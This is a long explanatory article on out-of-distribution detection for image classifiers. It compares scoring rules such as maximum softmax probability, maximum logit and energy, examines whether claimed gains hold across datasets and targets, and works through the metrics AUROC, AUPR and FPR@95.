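# Whether gains in out-of-distribution detection hold under other datasets, shifts and corruptions

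## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what counts as a gain

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that differ in kind from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which gave the task its name, raised the concern that medical models may keep issuing confident diagnoses for cases a human should examine. Dozens of detectors now exist, and a new one is usually reported to outperform earlier ones on a handful of standard datasets. Those results don't establish whether it would also do better on other datasets, with other classifiers or on corrupted images. Judging that requires a clear idea of what a detector computes and what it has to outperform.

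### From an answer to a decision

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses first computes a long list of numbers for each photograph, the features, in its second-to-last (penultimate) layer. The last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)). These probabilities add up to one over the three animals, with no option for "none of these", so the classifier labels a photograph of a car as a cat, a dog or a horse.

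The car's probabilities are often far from evenly spread, because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to training, which rewards only features that separate the training classes from one another. A network trained to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes both from a dog. If the dog shares a few features with trucks, the network may confidently label it a truck.

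A detector added to the classifier computes an OOD score S(x) for each input x. If the score reaches a threshold λ, the detector flags the input; otherwise the classifier's label stands. Engineers can set λ without any OOD data, for instance at the value that leaves 95% of ordinary animal photographs unflagged. One common measure of quality is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR@95), which here is the share of car photographs left unflagged at that threshold. The other is AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ordinary one, where 50% is chance.

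### Two kinds of shift and a blurred dog

In-distribution (ID) data is the kind of data the classifier was trained on. Inputs can depart from it in two ways. A semantic shift introduces new classes, such as a car among animals. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their true class, as when noise or fog is added or a cartoon replaces a photograph.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a shared benchmark for some forty detection methods, defines a distribution as OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for any δ below one and any ε above zero, some region holds more than δ of the first distribution's probability and less than ε of the reference's. Cars labelled "car" meet this definition relative to a set of animals. A collection of heavily blurred dogs would seem to meet it too, if the training photographs were all sharp. The paper nevertheless classes a blurred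 dog as ID, because its label is among the training labels and a person sorting animals would still call it a dog. Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier asked whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data, and they counted realistically distorted inputs among the possible OOD examples. A detector that flags the blurred dog is therefore correct under their definition but wrong under the newer one.

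Most current benchmarks test new-class detection, in which any image whose true class is a training class counts as ID, however it looks. These benchmarks mostly leave out ID images whose appearance has been altered. Full-spectrum detection includes these covariate-shifted ID images and requires the detector to accept them.

### The standard detectors

Eight scoring rules recur throughout the literature. All are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained classifier without retraining it. Papers differ on whether a high score means ID or OOD; below, a higher score always means more likely OOD. The vector h holds the penultimate features, and LSE(f) is log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

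| Detector | What it uses | OOD score S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | outputs | −max p_k |
| Maximum logit | outputs | −max f_k |
| Energy | outputs | −LSE(f) |
| Mahalanobis distance | features | smallest value over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_c), with class means μ_c and one shared covariance matrix C |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | features | distance from h to the k-th closest training feature vector |
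| ViM | both | α‖r(h)‖ − LSE(f), where r(h) is the part of h outside the main directions of the training features |
| ReAct | reshaped features, then outputs | −LSE(f) after capping every element of h at a constant |
| ASH | reshaped features, then outputs | −LSE(f) after removing most elements of h and simplifying the rest |

MSP treats low confidence as a sign that an input is OOD. It can work even though absolute confidence is a poor guide, because a detector only has to score ID inputs higher than OOD ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier of ten everyday classes, using photographs of scenes as OOD data. Its average confidence on the scenes was 72%, which is far too high, but the AUROC was 95%.

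The maximum logit addresses a problem that arises when a classifier has many similar classes. The classifier may split its probability for a photograph of a dog among several similar breeds, which makes the maximum softmax probability (MSP) low even though the image is familiar. The top logit does not shrink when a similar class also scores well. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found almost no difference between the two methods on a ten-class problem, where the maximum logit reached 90.22% AUROC and MSP reached 90.08%. With a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the average AUROC was 85.8% for the maximum logit and 76.0% for MSP.

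Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. Suppose an image of a dog gives the logits 10, 4 and 2 for dog, cat and horse, and an image of a car gives 6, 0 and −2. Each of the car's logits is four lower, so the softmax probabilities are identical (99.7% "dog" both times) and MSP gives both images the same score. The maximum logit differs between the two images, and so does the energy score. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score and showed that the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the maximum logit. ID inputs tend to have low energy and a high maximum logit, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. In the paper's example from real images, a classifier gave an ID photograph a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

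The size of the resulting gain depends on the measure. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, Liu and colleagues cut the share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six OOD datasets. Their abstract reports this eighteen-point drop. The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets, one of textures and one of house numbers.

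The Mahalanobis detector uses a model's features instead of its outputs. It measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, scaling distance by how widely the training features spread in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, arguing that features keep information lost in the output layer, which is tied to the labels. With house numbers as OOD data and 95% of ID images accepted, MSP caught 32.5% of the OOD images, the plain distance caught 54.5%, and the full method caught 96.4%. The full method adds a small perturbation to each input and combines distances from several layers, using weights fitted on validation samples. These two additions, which the formula in the table does not show, account for about two thirds of the improvement over MSP.

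Unlike the Mahalanobis score, KNN doesn't assume that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud of features, but it has to keep training features in memory. Neither distance helps when the network hasn't learnt the features that distinguish OOD data from the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs as OOD data. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7% because the dogs' features lay among those of the cats.

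ViM adds a feature signal to the energy score, so an input whose features point in directions that are rare in the training data gets a higher score, regardless of its logits. ReAct and ASH also combine features and logits, but they do it by changing the features before the last layer computes the logits. ReAct caps large activations, on the reasoning that OOD inputs can produce a few abnormally large ones that inflate the logits and make the input look familiar. ASH goes further and removes most of the feature vector.

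Unlike these post-hoc rules, training-time methods change how the classifier learns. Some normalise the length of its logit vector so that its confidence cannot grow without limit. Training with outlier data adds images from outside the training classes and penalises the network for confident predictions on them.

### From one baseline to hundreds of papers

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the baseline paper, which appeared at a conference in 2017, with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and the practice of building tests from existing datasets. These tests are easy to set up. Researchers train a model on one public dataset and check whether the score separates it from another with different classes. Each research group can also choose its own pairs of datasets.

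*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly perturbs the input. It reported that the share of OOD images missed when 95% of ID images are accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. A year later, Lee and colleagues used ODIN as a baseline. On one of their dataset pairs, ODIN caught only 45.6% of the OOD images at the same acceptance rate, while their own detector caught 90.9%. The two papers' results do not contradict each other, because the networks and datasets differed, but they show how little a headline figure carries over to other networks and datasets.

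*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (October 2025) proposed another score computed from the logits, the average gap between the largest logit and all the others. The paper proves that this score beats a softmax-based rival when the softmax temperature, a divisor that flattens the probabilities, exceeds 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, that threshold is nearly 2,000. Zhang and colleagues charted the test settings of more than a hundred recent papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern in the choice of datasets. Some methods had used the OOD test data for training or tuning.

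A few datasets come up repeatedly. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of which are hard to tell apart. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet images under 15 types of synthetic corruption, such as noise and blur, at five severities each. ImageNet-R shows 200 of the ImageNet classes in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons. OpenImage-O contains images selected from the Open Images collection as OOD data for ImageNet classifiers. In a full-spectrum test, a detector should accept images from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R and flag those from OpenImage-O.

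### A recent claim and what it would have to survive

A gain is a detector's improvement over a baseline, normally MSP, on the same classifier and the same test data. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, November 2025) makes a typical claim of such a gain. It starts from the idea that a classifier that labels an image "cat" also tends to rank the remaining classes in a characteristic order. The method extracts one fixed ranking per class from a first network, trains a second network to reproduce the rankings, and scores an input by how far its logits depart from the expected order and size.

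The abstract reports state-of-the-art results with a 4.3% reduction in FPR@95, the share of OOD images that slip through when 95% of ID images pass. This is a relative reduction, from 52.30% for the strongest competitor, which trains with outlier data, to 50.05% on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. (The paper also calls this subset TinyImageNet, a name that Zhang and colleagues use for a different dataset.) The results below are compared with MSP on near-OOD data, the test sets that are hard to tell from ID data.

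| Training data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, RankOOD | FPR@95, MSP | FPR@95, RankOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 90.21 | 48.17 | 31.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 80.67 | 54.80 | 52.59 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 85.30 | 54.82 | 50.05 |

RankOOD is ahead in every row, but the size of its lead varies considerably. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC gain is 0.40 points, equal to RankOOD's standard deviation over three training runs. The plain maximum logit scores 81.05 there, higher than either method.

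These differences are also hard to call gains because the comparison mixes a new score with a new classifier. The MSP figures agree to the second decimal with those of Zhang and colleagues, who trained their classifiers for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Denipitiyage and colleagues trained theirs for 500 epochs on the CIFAR sets and 300 on ImageNet-200, with a different loss. One of their examples suggests that the new classifier matters more. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, MSP on the ordinary network missed 24.2% of the OOD images. Retraining alone reduced this to about 15.2%, and the new score reduced it further to 12.2%, so about three quarters of the improvement came from retraining. Denipitiyage and colleagues also attribute the primary gains to the training objective.

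Testing whether the claim holds elsewhere first requires a baseline trained for as long as the method. The method would then have to keep its lead on OOD images that played no part in tuning, because its score contains weights fitted on validation data to separate ID from OOD. It would also have to keep its lead on other networks and larger problems, because every result in the table comes from a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, and the largest problem has 200 classes. The test also leaves out blurred and restyled ID images. A detector that responds to disturbed class rankings could well flag the blurred dog if blur disturbs the ranking as much as a new class does, and only a test with such images can settle that.

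## Deciding what the detector should flag

Whether a detector should flag a blurred image of a dog depends on what the detector is for. Researchers have pursued three targets, often without saying which: inputs from new classes, inputs the classifier gets wrong, and inputs from a changed distribution. A score can beat MSP on one target and do worse than MSP on another, so a claimed gain means little without a stated target.

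### Four photographs under three targets

To see the difference, suppose the classifier of cats, dogs and horses was trained only on sharp photographs and is now given four new photographs.

| Photograph | New classes | Classifier's errors | Any change in the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog, labelled "dog" | accept | accept | accept |
| Sharp dog, labelled "cat" | accept | flag | accept |
| Blurred dog, labelled "dog" | accept | accept | flag |
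| Sheep, labelled "dog" | flag | flag | flag |

New-class detection depends only on the true class, so it accepts every dog. Failure detection flags any image whose true class differs from the classifier's label. It always flags the sheep because the classifier has no label for it. Shift detection depends only on the source of the photograph. It accepts the mislabelled dog, which came from the same source as the training data, and flags the blurred dog, which did not. If the classifier had called the blurred dog a horse, failure detection would flag it too, and only new-class detection would accept it.

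A single blurred photograph is weak evidence that the distribution has changed, but a hundred in a row suggest a dirty lens. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish tests on one input from tests on a window, a batch of inputs from the stream. They score every input in the window and in a reference batch, then measure the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). They also note that some shifts are harmless, such as mild corruptions that do not reduce the classifier's performance, and they advise practitioners to concentrate on shifts that degrade predictions, which brings shift detection close to failure detection.

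Detecting a change in appearance may not require any knowledge of classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports near-perfect detection of covariate shift with a simple probabilistic model of low-level feature statistics. A high AUROC on that task is not evidence that a detector recognises new classes.

Researchers disagree most about covariate-shifted images. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) lists studies that count all of them as ID and others that count all of them as OOD. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, point out that accepting every shifted image implicitly assumes the classifier labels them all correctly, while rejecting every one assumes it labels them all wrongly. In practice, classifiers label some correctly and others wrongly. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and cartoons, an ordinary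 ResNet-50 labeled 36.2% of the images correctly, and a ResNet-50 from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, labeled 60.6% correctly. Averly and Chao propose accepting an image if the deployed classifier gets it right and rejecting it otherwise, which is failure detection as defined in the table.

### Why maximum logit wins one test and loses the other

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) scored nine detectors under both definitions, using the same images and the same 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The unseen data was ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked set of images from other classes. The maximum logit beat MSP in new-class detection, with an average AUROC of 80.5% against 79.8%, but trailed it in failure detection, with 84.1% against 86.9%.

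MSP also came first in the paper's four other failure-detection tests. Its margin over the next-best detector ranged from 0.8 points with OpenImage-O as the unseen data to 4.4 points when the researchers replaced the ordinary ID images with ImageNet-R.

The reversal looks odd because both tasks require the detector to flag unseen classes. Yang and colleagues explained it by splitting the ID images into those the classifier had labelled correctly and those it had mislabelled, then comparing each group with the unseen classes. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

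| How often … | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| an unseen class scores as more suspicious than a correctly labelled ID image | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| an unseen class scores as more suspicious than a mislabelled ID image | 54.7 | 61.8 |
| a mislabelled ID image scores as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one | 86.4 | 77.7 |

In the paper's ranking analysis, the maximum logit and MSP rank the unseen classes in ImageNet-OOD almost identically. They differ mainly on mislabelled ID images, which the maximum logit ranks as more in-distribution than MSP does. MSP is slightly better at ranking correctly labelled images as in-distribution.

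New-class AUROC is an average of the first two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy a:

AUROC(new class) = a × AUROC(correct ID) + (1 − a) × AUROC(mislabelled ID)

At an assumed accuracy of 78%, the formula gives 79.8% for MSP and 80.9% for the maximum logit, close to the measured values. The maximum logit's whole advantage comes from the second term, which shrinks as classifiers become more accurate. If the figures in the table stayed the same, MSP would score higher than the maximum logit once accuracy passed about 92%.

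Failure detection combines the first and third rows instead, because the detector should now also flag images the classifier mislabels. MSP leads in both rows. At the same assumed accuracy, mislabelled images from the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set would make up about a quarter of the inputs to flag. The weighted averages then come to 86.8% and 84.1%, almost exactly what Yang and colleagues measured.

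An image can have a high maximum logit even when the classifier gets it wrong. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a photograph of a dog gives logits of 10 for cat, 9.8 for dog and 2 for horse. The classifier wrongly answers "cat" with a confidence of only 55%, so the image looks doubtful under MSP. But the maximum logit is 10, as high as for a dog the classifier recognises with high confidence. Ignoring other classes with nearly equal logits helps with similar breeds, but a nearly equal logit is also a common sign of a wrong answer.

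### Other tests of failure detection

The result rests on more than one dataset. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, had already noticed that several research fields claim to catch a classifier's failures but test for different things. OOD researchers test on new classes, while misclassification researchers mostly use ordinary test images. Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from these fields on one benchmark. It covers six datasets, including wildlife-camera photographs and medical images, and four sources of failure: ordinary images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, corruptions and new classes. They used small convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

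Their main measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). The system discards images in the order the detector ranks them, from most to least suspicious, and AURC is the error rate among the remaining images, averaged over all cut-off points. A lower AURC is better. None of the published methods beat the softmax baselines across the range of failure sources.

For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, MSP had a lower AURC than the maximum logit on ordinary test images (7.0% against 8.8%) and on corrupted images (28.9% against 31.2%). When pictures from a small ImageNet-derived dataset served as new classes, the maximum logit had the lower AURC, at 27.0% against 32.1% for MSP.

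Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the advantage of OOD methods almost vanishes once the new classes resemble the training classes. Their results for the Mahalanobis distance are slightly better than that conclusion suggests. With the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 as the new classes, it had an AURC of 21.9%, compared with 23.8% for MSP (lower is better). On corrupted CIFAR-100 images it did worse than MSP, with 8.3% against 6.9%.

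Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical fault that makes MSP look worse than it is. In 32-bit arithmetic, the softmax rounds very high confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, moving to 64 bits raised MSP's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones from 85.85% to 94.90%. Part of a reported gain over MSP may therefore come from rounding when the classifier is very confident. They recommend using 64-bit logits or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax.

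Averly and Chao tested five post-hoc detectors on ImageNet classifiers, including ResNets of different depths, a vision transformer and CLIP models. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images and counted how many misclassified ones the detector also accepted. MSP accepted the fewest with every classifier. On four covariate-shifted datasets, it was also generally the best at separating correctly classified images from misclassified ones. On eight datasets of unseen classes, no detector was consistently best, and the ranking depended on the classifier.

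*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) finds that AURC fails key requirements for a measure of selective classification and proposes a replacement. The case for MSP does not depend on AURC, because Yang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with AUROC, and Averly and Chao did so with error rates at a fixed threshold.

Work from 2026 mostly agrees. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) both state that elaborate or OOD-oriented scores tend to do poorly at failure detection, but they are summarising older studies. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) adds new data from 21 detectors on 56 differently trained ResNet-50s. It describes MSP as highly sensitive to whether the classifier is right and finds that OOD performance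 depends strongly on how the detector and training method interact.

The remaining disagreement is whether MSP is good enough. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) argues that a score computed only from the logits discards the geometry of the features, which could help expose confident errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers that can abstain on artificial data and on cancer images from an unfamiliar hospital system, and found that they became confidently wrong as the shift grew. MSP can therefore outperform every other score in a comparison and still miss many important errors.

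### Where new classes are the right target

Some users want a detector to flag only new classes. Yang and colleagues give the examples of data collection and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning new classes after its initial training. A wildlife survey, for instance, might send flagged photographs to an expert, who names any species the classifier lacks. Photographs of known species waste the expert's time, even if the classifier mislabelled them. The maximum logit ranks unseen classes above mislabelled ID images more often than MSP does (61.8% against 54.7%). This is a small improvement for the survey, although Yang and colleagues call the behaviour the opposite of ideal for catching failures.

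Another advantage of new-class labels is that, unlike failure labels, they stay the same when the classifier changes. Labels that change can distort a comparison. A training method that makes a classifier worse may add errors that are easy to spot, which raises the detector's score. Jaeger and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with ConfidNet, a method that trains an extra network to estimate confidence. ConfidNet had a better AUROC for detecting errors than a softmax baseline that averages repeated predictions with parts of the network randomly switched off. But the baseline's classifier made fewer errors, and the baseline had the lower AURC on CIFAR-100, 6.7% against 7.3%.

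Even within new-class detection, researchers must decide how to score misclassified ID images. The usual protocol rewards a detector for accepting them. Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving them out, so that the test neither rewards nor penalises a detector for missing ordinary errors. On the ImageNet-OOD figures, that would turn the maximum logit's lead of 0.7 points into a deficit of 0.6. The proposal suits a user who cares about failures and wants to study new classes separately, but it would hide the property that makes the maximum logit useful to the wildlife survey.

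*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats OOD detection and failure prediction as complementary and evaluates them together. A system can need both, for example to withhold doubtful labels from users and to collect new species. In that case, reporting the two results separately shows whether improving one made the other worse.

### Writing the target down before the test

A usable definition of the target assigns "accept", "flag" or "leave out" to each kind of image in the test, including the mislabelled sharp dog, the correctly labelled blurred dog and the mislabelled blurred dog. It also specifies whether the detector works on single images or batches and what happens to a flagged input. If the target is failure detection, the definition must specify the classifier, because changing the classifier changes which images the detector should flag.

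The statement should also specify which images are used to set the threshold. Averly and Chao compared a threshold that accepts 95% of all ID images with one that accepts 95% of those the classifier labels correctly. The second is stricter, because detectors tend to score misclassified images as more likely to be OOD. With a ResNet-50, every detector wrongly accepted a smaller share of unseen-class images at the second threshold. MSP improved the most and matched the more advanced methods, so a gain over MSP at the first threshold could disappear at the second.

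For the wildlife survey, the statement might be: "Flag single photographs of species outside the training list. Accept all others, including blurred and mislabelled ones. Set the threshold to accept 95% of photographs of listed species." A service that shows labels directly to the public would need: "Flag any photograph that the current classifier mislabels, whatever the cause. Accept all others, including blurred ones. Set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly labelled photographs." The evidence from ImageNet-OOD slightly favours the maximum logit for the survey and suggests that the public service should start with MSP.

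## Measuring detection with AUROC, false positive rates and thresholds

Even with a written target for which images a detector should flag, accuracy is a poor measure of how well it flags them. If 99 of every 100 photographs show animals on the training list, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted AUROC, which doesn't require picking a threshold. But a detector in use needs one, and a gain in AUROC may not carry over to the threshold its users pick.

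### Ten photographs scored by hand

Suppose a new-class detector attached to the classifier of cats, dogs and horses scores ten photographs, six ID and four OOD. The table lists them from most to least suspicious. Each row gives the result of setting the threshold λ at that row's score, which flags that photograph and every one above it.

| Score | Photograph | OOD caught (of 4) | ID flagged (of 6) | Precision |
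|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | car (OOD) | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.80 | blurred dog (ID) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.70 | sheep (OOD) | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.60 | truck (OOD) | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.45 | horse (ID) | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.35 | goat (OOD) | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.30 | cat (ID) | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| 0.20 | dog (ID) | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.10 | cat (ID) | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| 0.05 | horse (ID) | 4 | 6 | 40% |

If OOD is the positive class, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD photographs flagged and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID photographs flagged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as λ falls. In this example, the curve rises by a quarter at each OOD photograph and moves right by a sixth at each ID photograph.

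AUROC is the area under this curve. Each ID photograph contributes a strip one sixth wide, whose height is the share of OOD photographs that score higher than it. The strip is 1/4 high for the blurred dog, 3/4 for the horse at 0.45 and 1 for the other four, so the area is (0.25 + 0.75 + 4) / 6 = 83.3%. AUROC is also the share of ID-OOD pairs in which the OOD photograph scores higher, with ties counted as half, and here that is 20 of 24 pairs.

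Precision is the share of flagged photographs that are OOD. The precision–recall curve plots it against recall, another name for TPR. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, computes the area under that curve (AUPR) as average precision, which weights each precision by the recall gained at that point. Each OOD photograph adds a quarter to recall, so AUPR is (1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 4 = 77.1%. With ID as the positive class, the calculation starts from the bottom of the table and gives 91.7%. The first version is called AUPR-Out and the second AUPR-In.

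FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a single threshold, where the detector catches at least 95% of OOD photographs. Catching 95% of four photographs requires catching all four, so λ has to drop to 0.35. The detector then flags two of the six ID photographs, so FPR@95 is 33%.

### One name for two error rates

Swapping the positive class leaves AUROC unchanged but changes what FPR@95 measures. With ID as positive, the detector must accept at least 95% of the ID photographs, here all six. The threshold must therefore be above the blurred dog's score of 0.80, so the detector also accepts three of the four OOD photographs. For the same ten scores, FPR@95 is now 75%.

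Both conventions are nearly as old as the field. The ODIN paper, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), counted ID as positive, while *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) counted OOD as positive. Two papers from May 2026 still differed. *What Information Matters?* defined the false positive rate as the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* defined it as the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID.

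Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers cite one another and switch between the two conventions without explanation, and they add a subscript to show which class is positive. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, instead use "FNR@95" for the share of ID inputs flagged, because they count ID as positive. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) uses "TPR95" for the share of OOD inputs caught when 5% of ID inputs are flagged, so the 95 does not refer to the TPR. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark, counts OOD as positive but measures FPR at the point where 95% of ID data is correctly classified, which, read literally, fixes the FPR at 5% for every detector.

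The mismatch can affect comparisons even on the same images. *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced the hand-checked OOD set NINCO, treats ID as the positive class, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive when they test on NINCO. The MSP figures in the RankOOD results match those of Zhang and colleagues. If the RankOOD results also use the same definition, the 48.17% false positive rate for MSP on CIFAR-10 is the share of ID images flagged as OOD, not the share of near-OOD images accepted as ID.

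Labelling a false positive rate "OOD accepted" or "ID flagged" shows which error it measures. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs depends only on ID data, so it stays the same for every OOD test set. Engineers can't set a threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs unless they know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive, because that threshold changes with the OOD set.

### Equal AUROC, opposite error rates

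One hypothetical detector, A, scores 90% of OOD inputs above every ID input and the other 10% below every ID input, perhaps because the classifier mistakes some sheep for ordinary dogs. Another, B, scores all OOD inputs above 90% of ID inputs but below the remaining 10%, which might be badly blurred dogs. For both detectors, the OOD input scores higher in 90% of OOD-ID pairs.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
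|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
| FPR@95 (OOD accepted) | 10% | 100% |
| FPR@95 (ID flagged) | 100% | 10% |
| OOD caught if at most 5% of ID may be flagged | 90% | 0% |
| OOD caught if at most 10% of ID may be flagged | 90% | 100% |

A user who can tolerate at most 5% of ID inputs being flagged should choose A. Choosing by the OOD-positive version of FPR@95 would have led to B, which catches no OOD inputs within that limit. If the limit is 10%, B is the better choice. Such a user needs to know the share of OOD inputs caught at a stated false alarm rate, which *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports as the TPR at N% FPR.

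Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) recall in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that, in theory, the likelihood ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x) catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs at every false alarm rate. Thresholding it flags the inputs where OOD density is highest relative to ID density. But nobody knows the two densities, so practical detectors only approximate the ratio. Their ROC curves can cross, and then no single number ranks the detectors correctly for all users.

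In real results, AUROC and FPR@95 disagree less sharply. The energy score, for example, greatly improved FPR@95 (OOD accepted) but only slightly improved AUROC. *AnomalyClaw* (2026), an agent for finding visual anomalies, improved AUROC on the BraTS medical images but worsened the false positive rate at 95% recall by three points. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in a simulated lunar lander. For eight of the nine, the detector with the highest AUROC also had the lowest FPR@95 (ID flagged). For the ninth, the detector with the lowest FPR@95 had a rate of 76.4%, against 87.6% for the detector with the highest AUROC, but its own AUROC was 48.9%, slightly worse than chance.

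### When OOD inputs are rare

AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but precision does. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

At λ = 0.60, the detector in the first example catches three quarters of OOD photographs and flags a sixth of ID ones. Its precision is 75% because 40% of the photographs are OOD. If the same rates hold for 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are OOD, the detector catches 75 of them and also flags 1,650 ID photographs. Precision falls to 4.3%, but AUROC is still 83.3%. For at least half of the alarms to be correct while the detector catches the same share of OOD photographs, it would have to flag no more than about 0.76% of ID photographs, so a result measured at a 5% false positive rate would be of very little use to this user.

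AUPR accounts for how rare OOD inputs are, but only at the OOD share in the test set. A detector with random scores has an expected AUPR-Out roughly equal to that share. Zhang and colleagues test ImageNet classifiers on 45,000 ID images, so random scores would give about 52% on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set with 49,000 images, and about 12% on NINCO, which has 5,879. The outlier-exposure experiments avoid this variation by using one OOD image for every five ID images, and the graph survey reports average precision separately for each OOD share. These practices help only if one of the shares is close to what users will encounter.

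### What a pooled figure can hide

Suppose a test compares n ID inputs with m OOD inputs. Leaving ties aside, AUROC is the number of pairs in which the OOD input scores higher, divided by nm. If the ID set consists of parts with n₁, n₂, … inputs, each pair belongs to exactly one part, and part k contributes n_k × m × AUROC_k of the winning pairs. Dividing by nm gives

AUROC(pooled) = (n₁/n) × AUROC₁ + (n₂/n) × AUROC₂ + …

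where every part faces the same OOD inputs. The accuracy-weighted average for correctly labelled and mislabelled images is a special case. In the first example, the five sharp ID photographs have an AUROC of 95% and the blurred dog has 25%. The average, 5/6 × 95% + 1/6 × 25%, is the 83.3% computed earlier. A reader who sees only that figure would not know that three of the four OOD photographs look more familiar to the detector than the blurred dog does.

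Gains average in the same way. If a detector beats MSP by 2 points on 9,000 clean images and trails it by 10 points on 1,000 corrupted ones, its pooled gain is 0.8 points. Zhang and colleagues pool clean and covariate-shifted ID images in their full-spectrum tests, so those scores also depend on the proportion of each.

Pooling changes the threshold, so FPR@95 (OOD accepted) is not an average of this kind. Accepting 95% of those 10,000 images allows 500 rejections, and all 500 could be corrupted images. The threshold would then reject half of the corrupted images while nominally accepting 95% of ID data.

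Pooling OOD data raises the same issue. In a merged set of SSB-hard and NINCO, SSB-hard would have 89% of the weight. *In or Out?* instead gives each OOD class equal weight. This keeps large classes from dominating, but classes with few images add noise.

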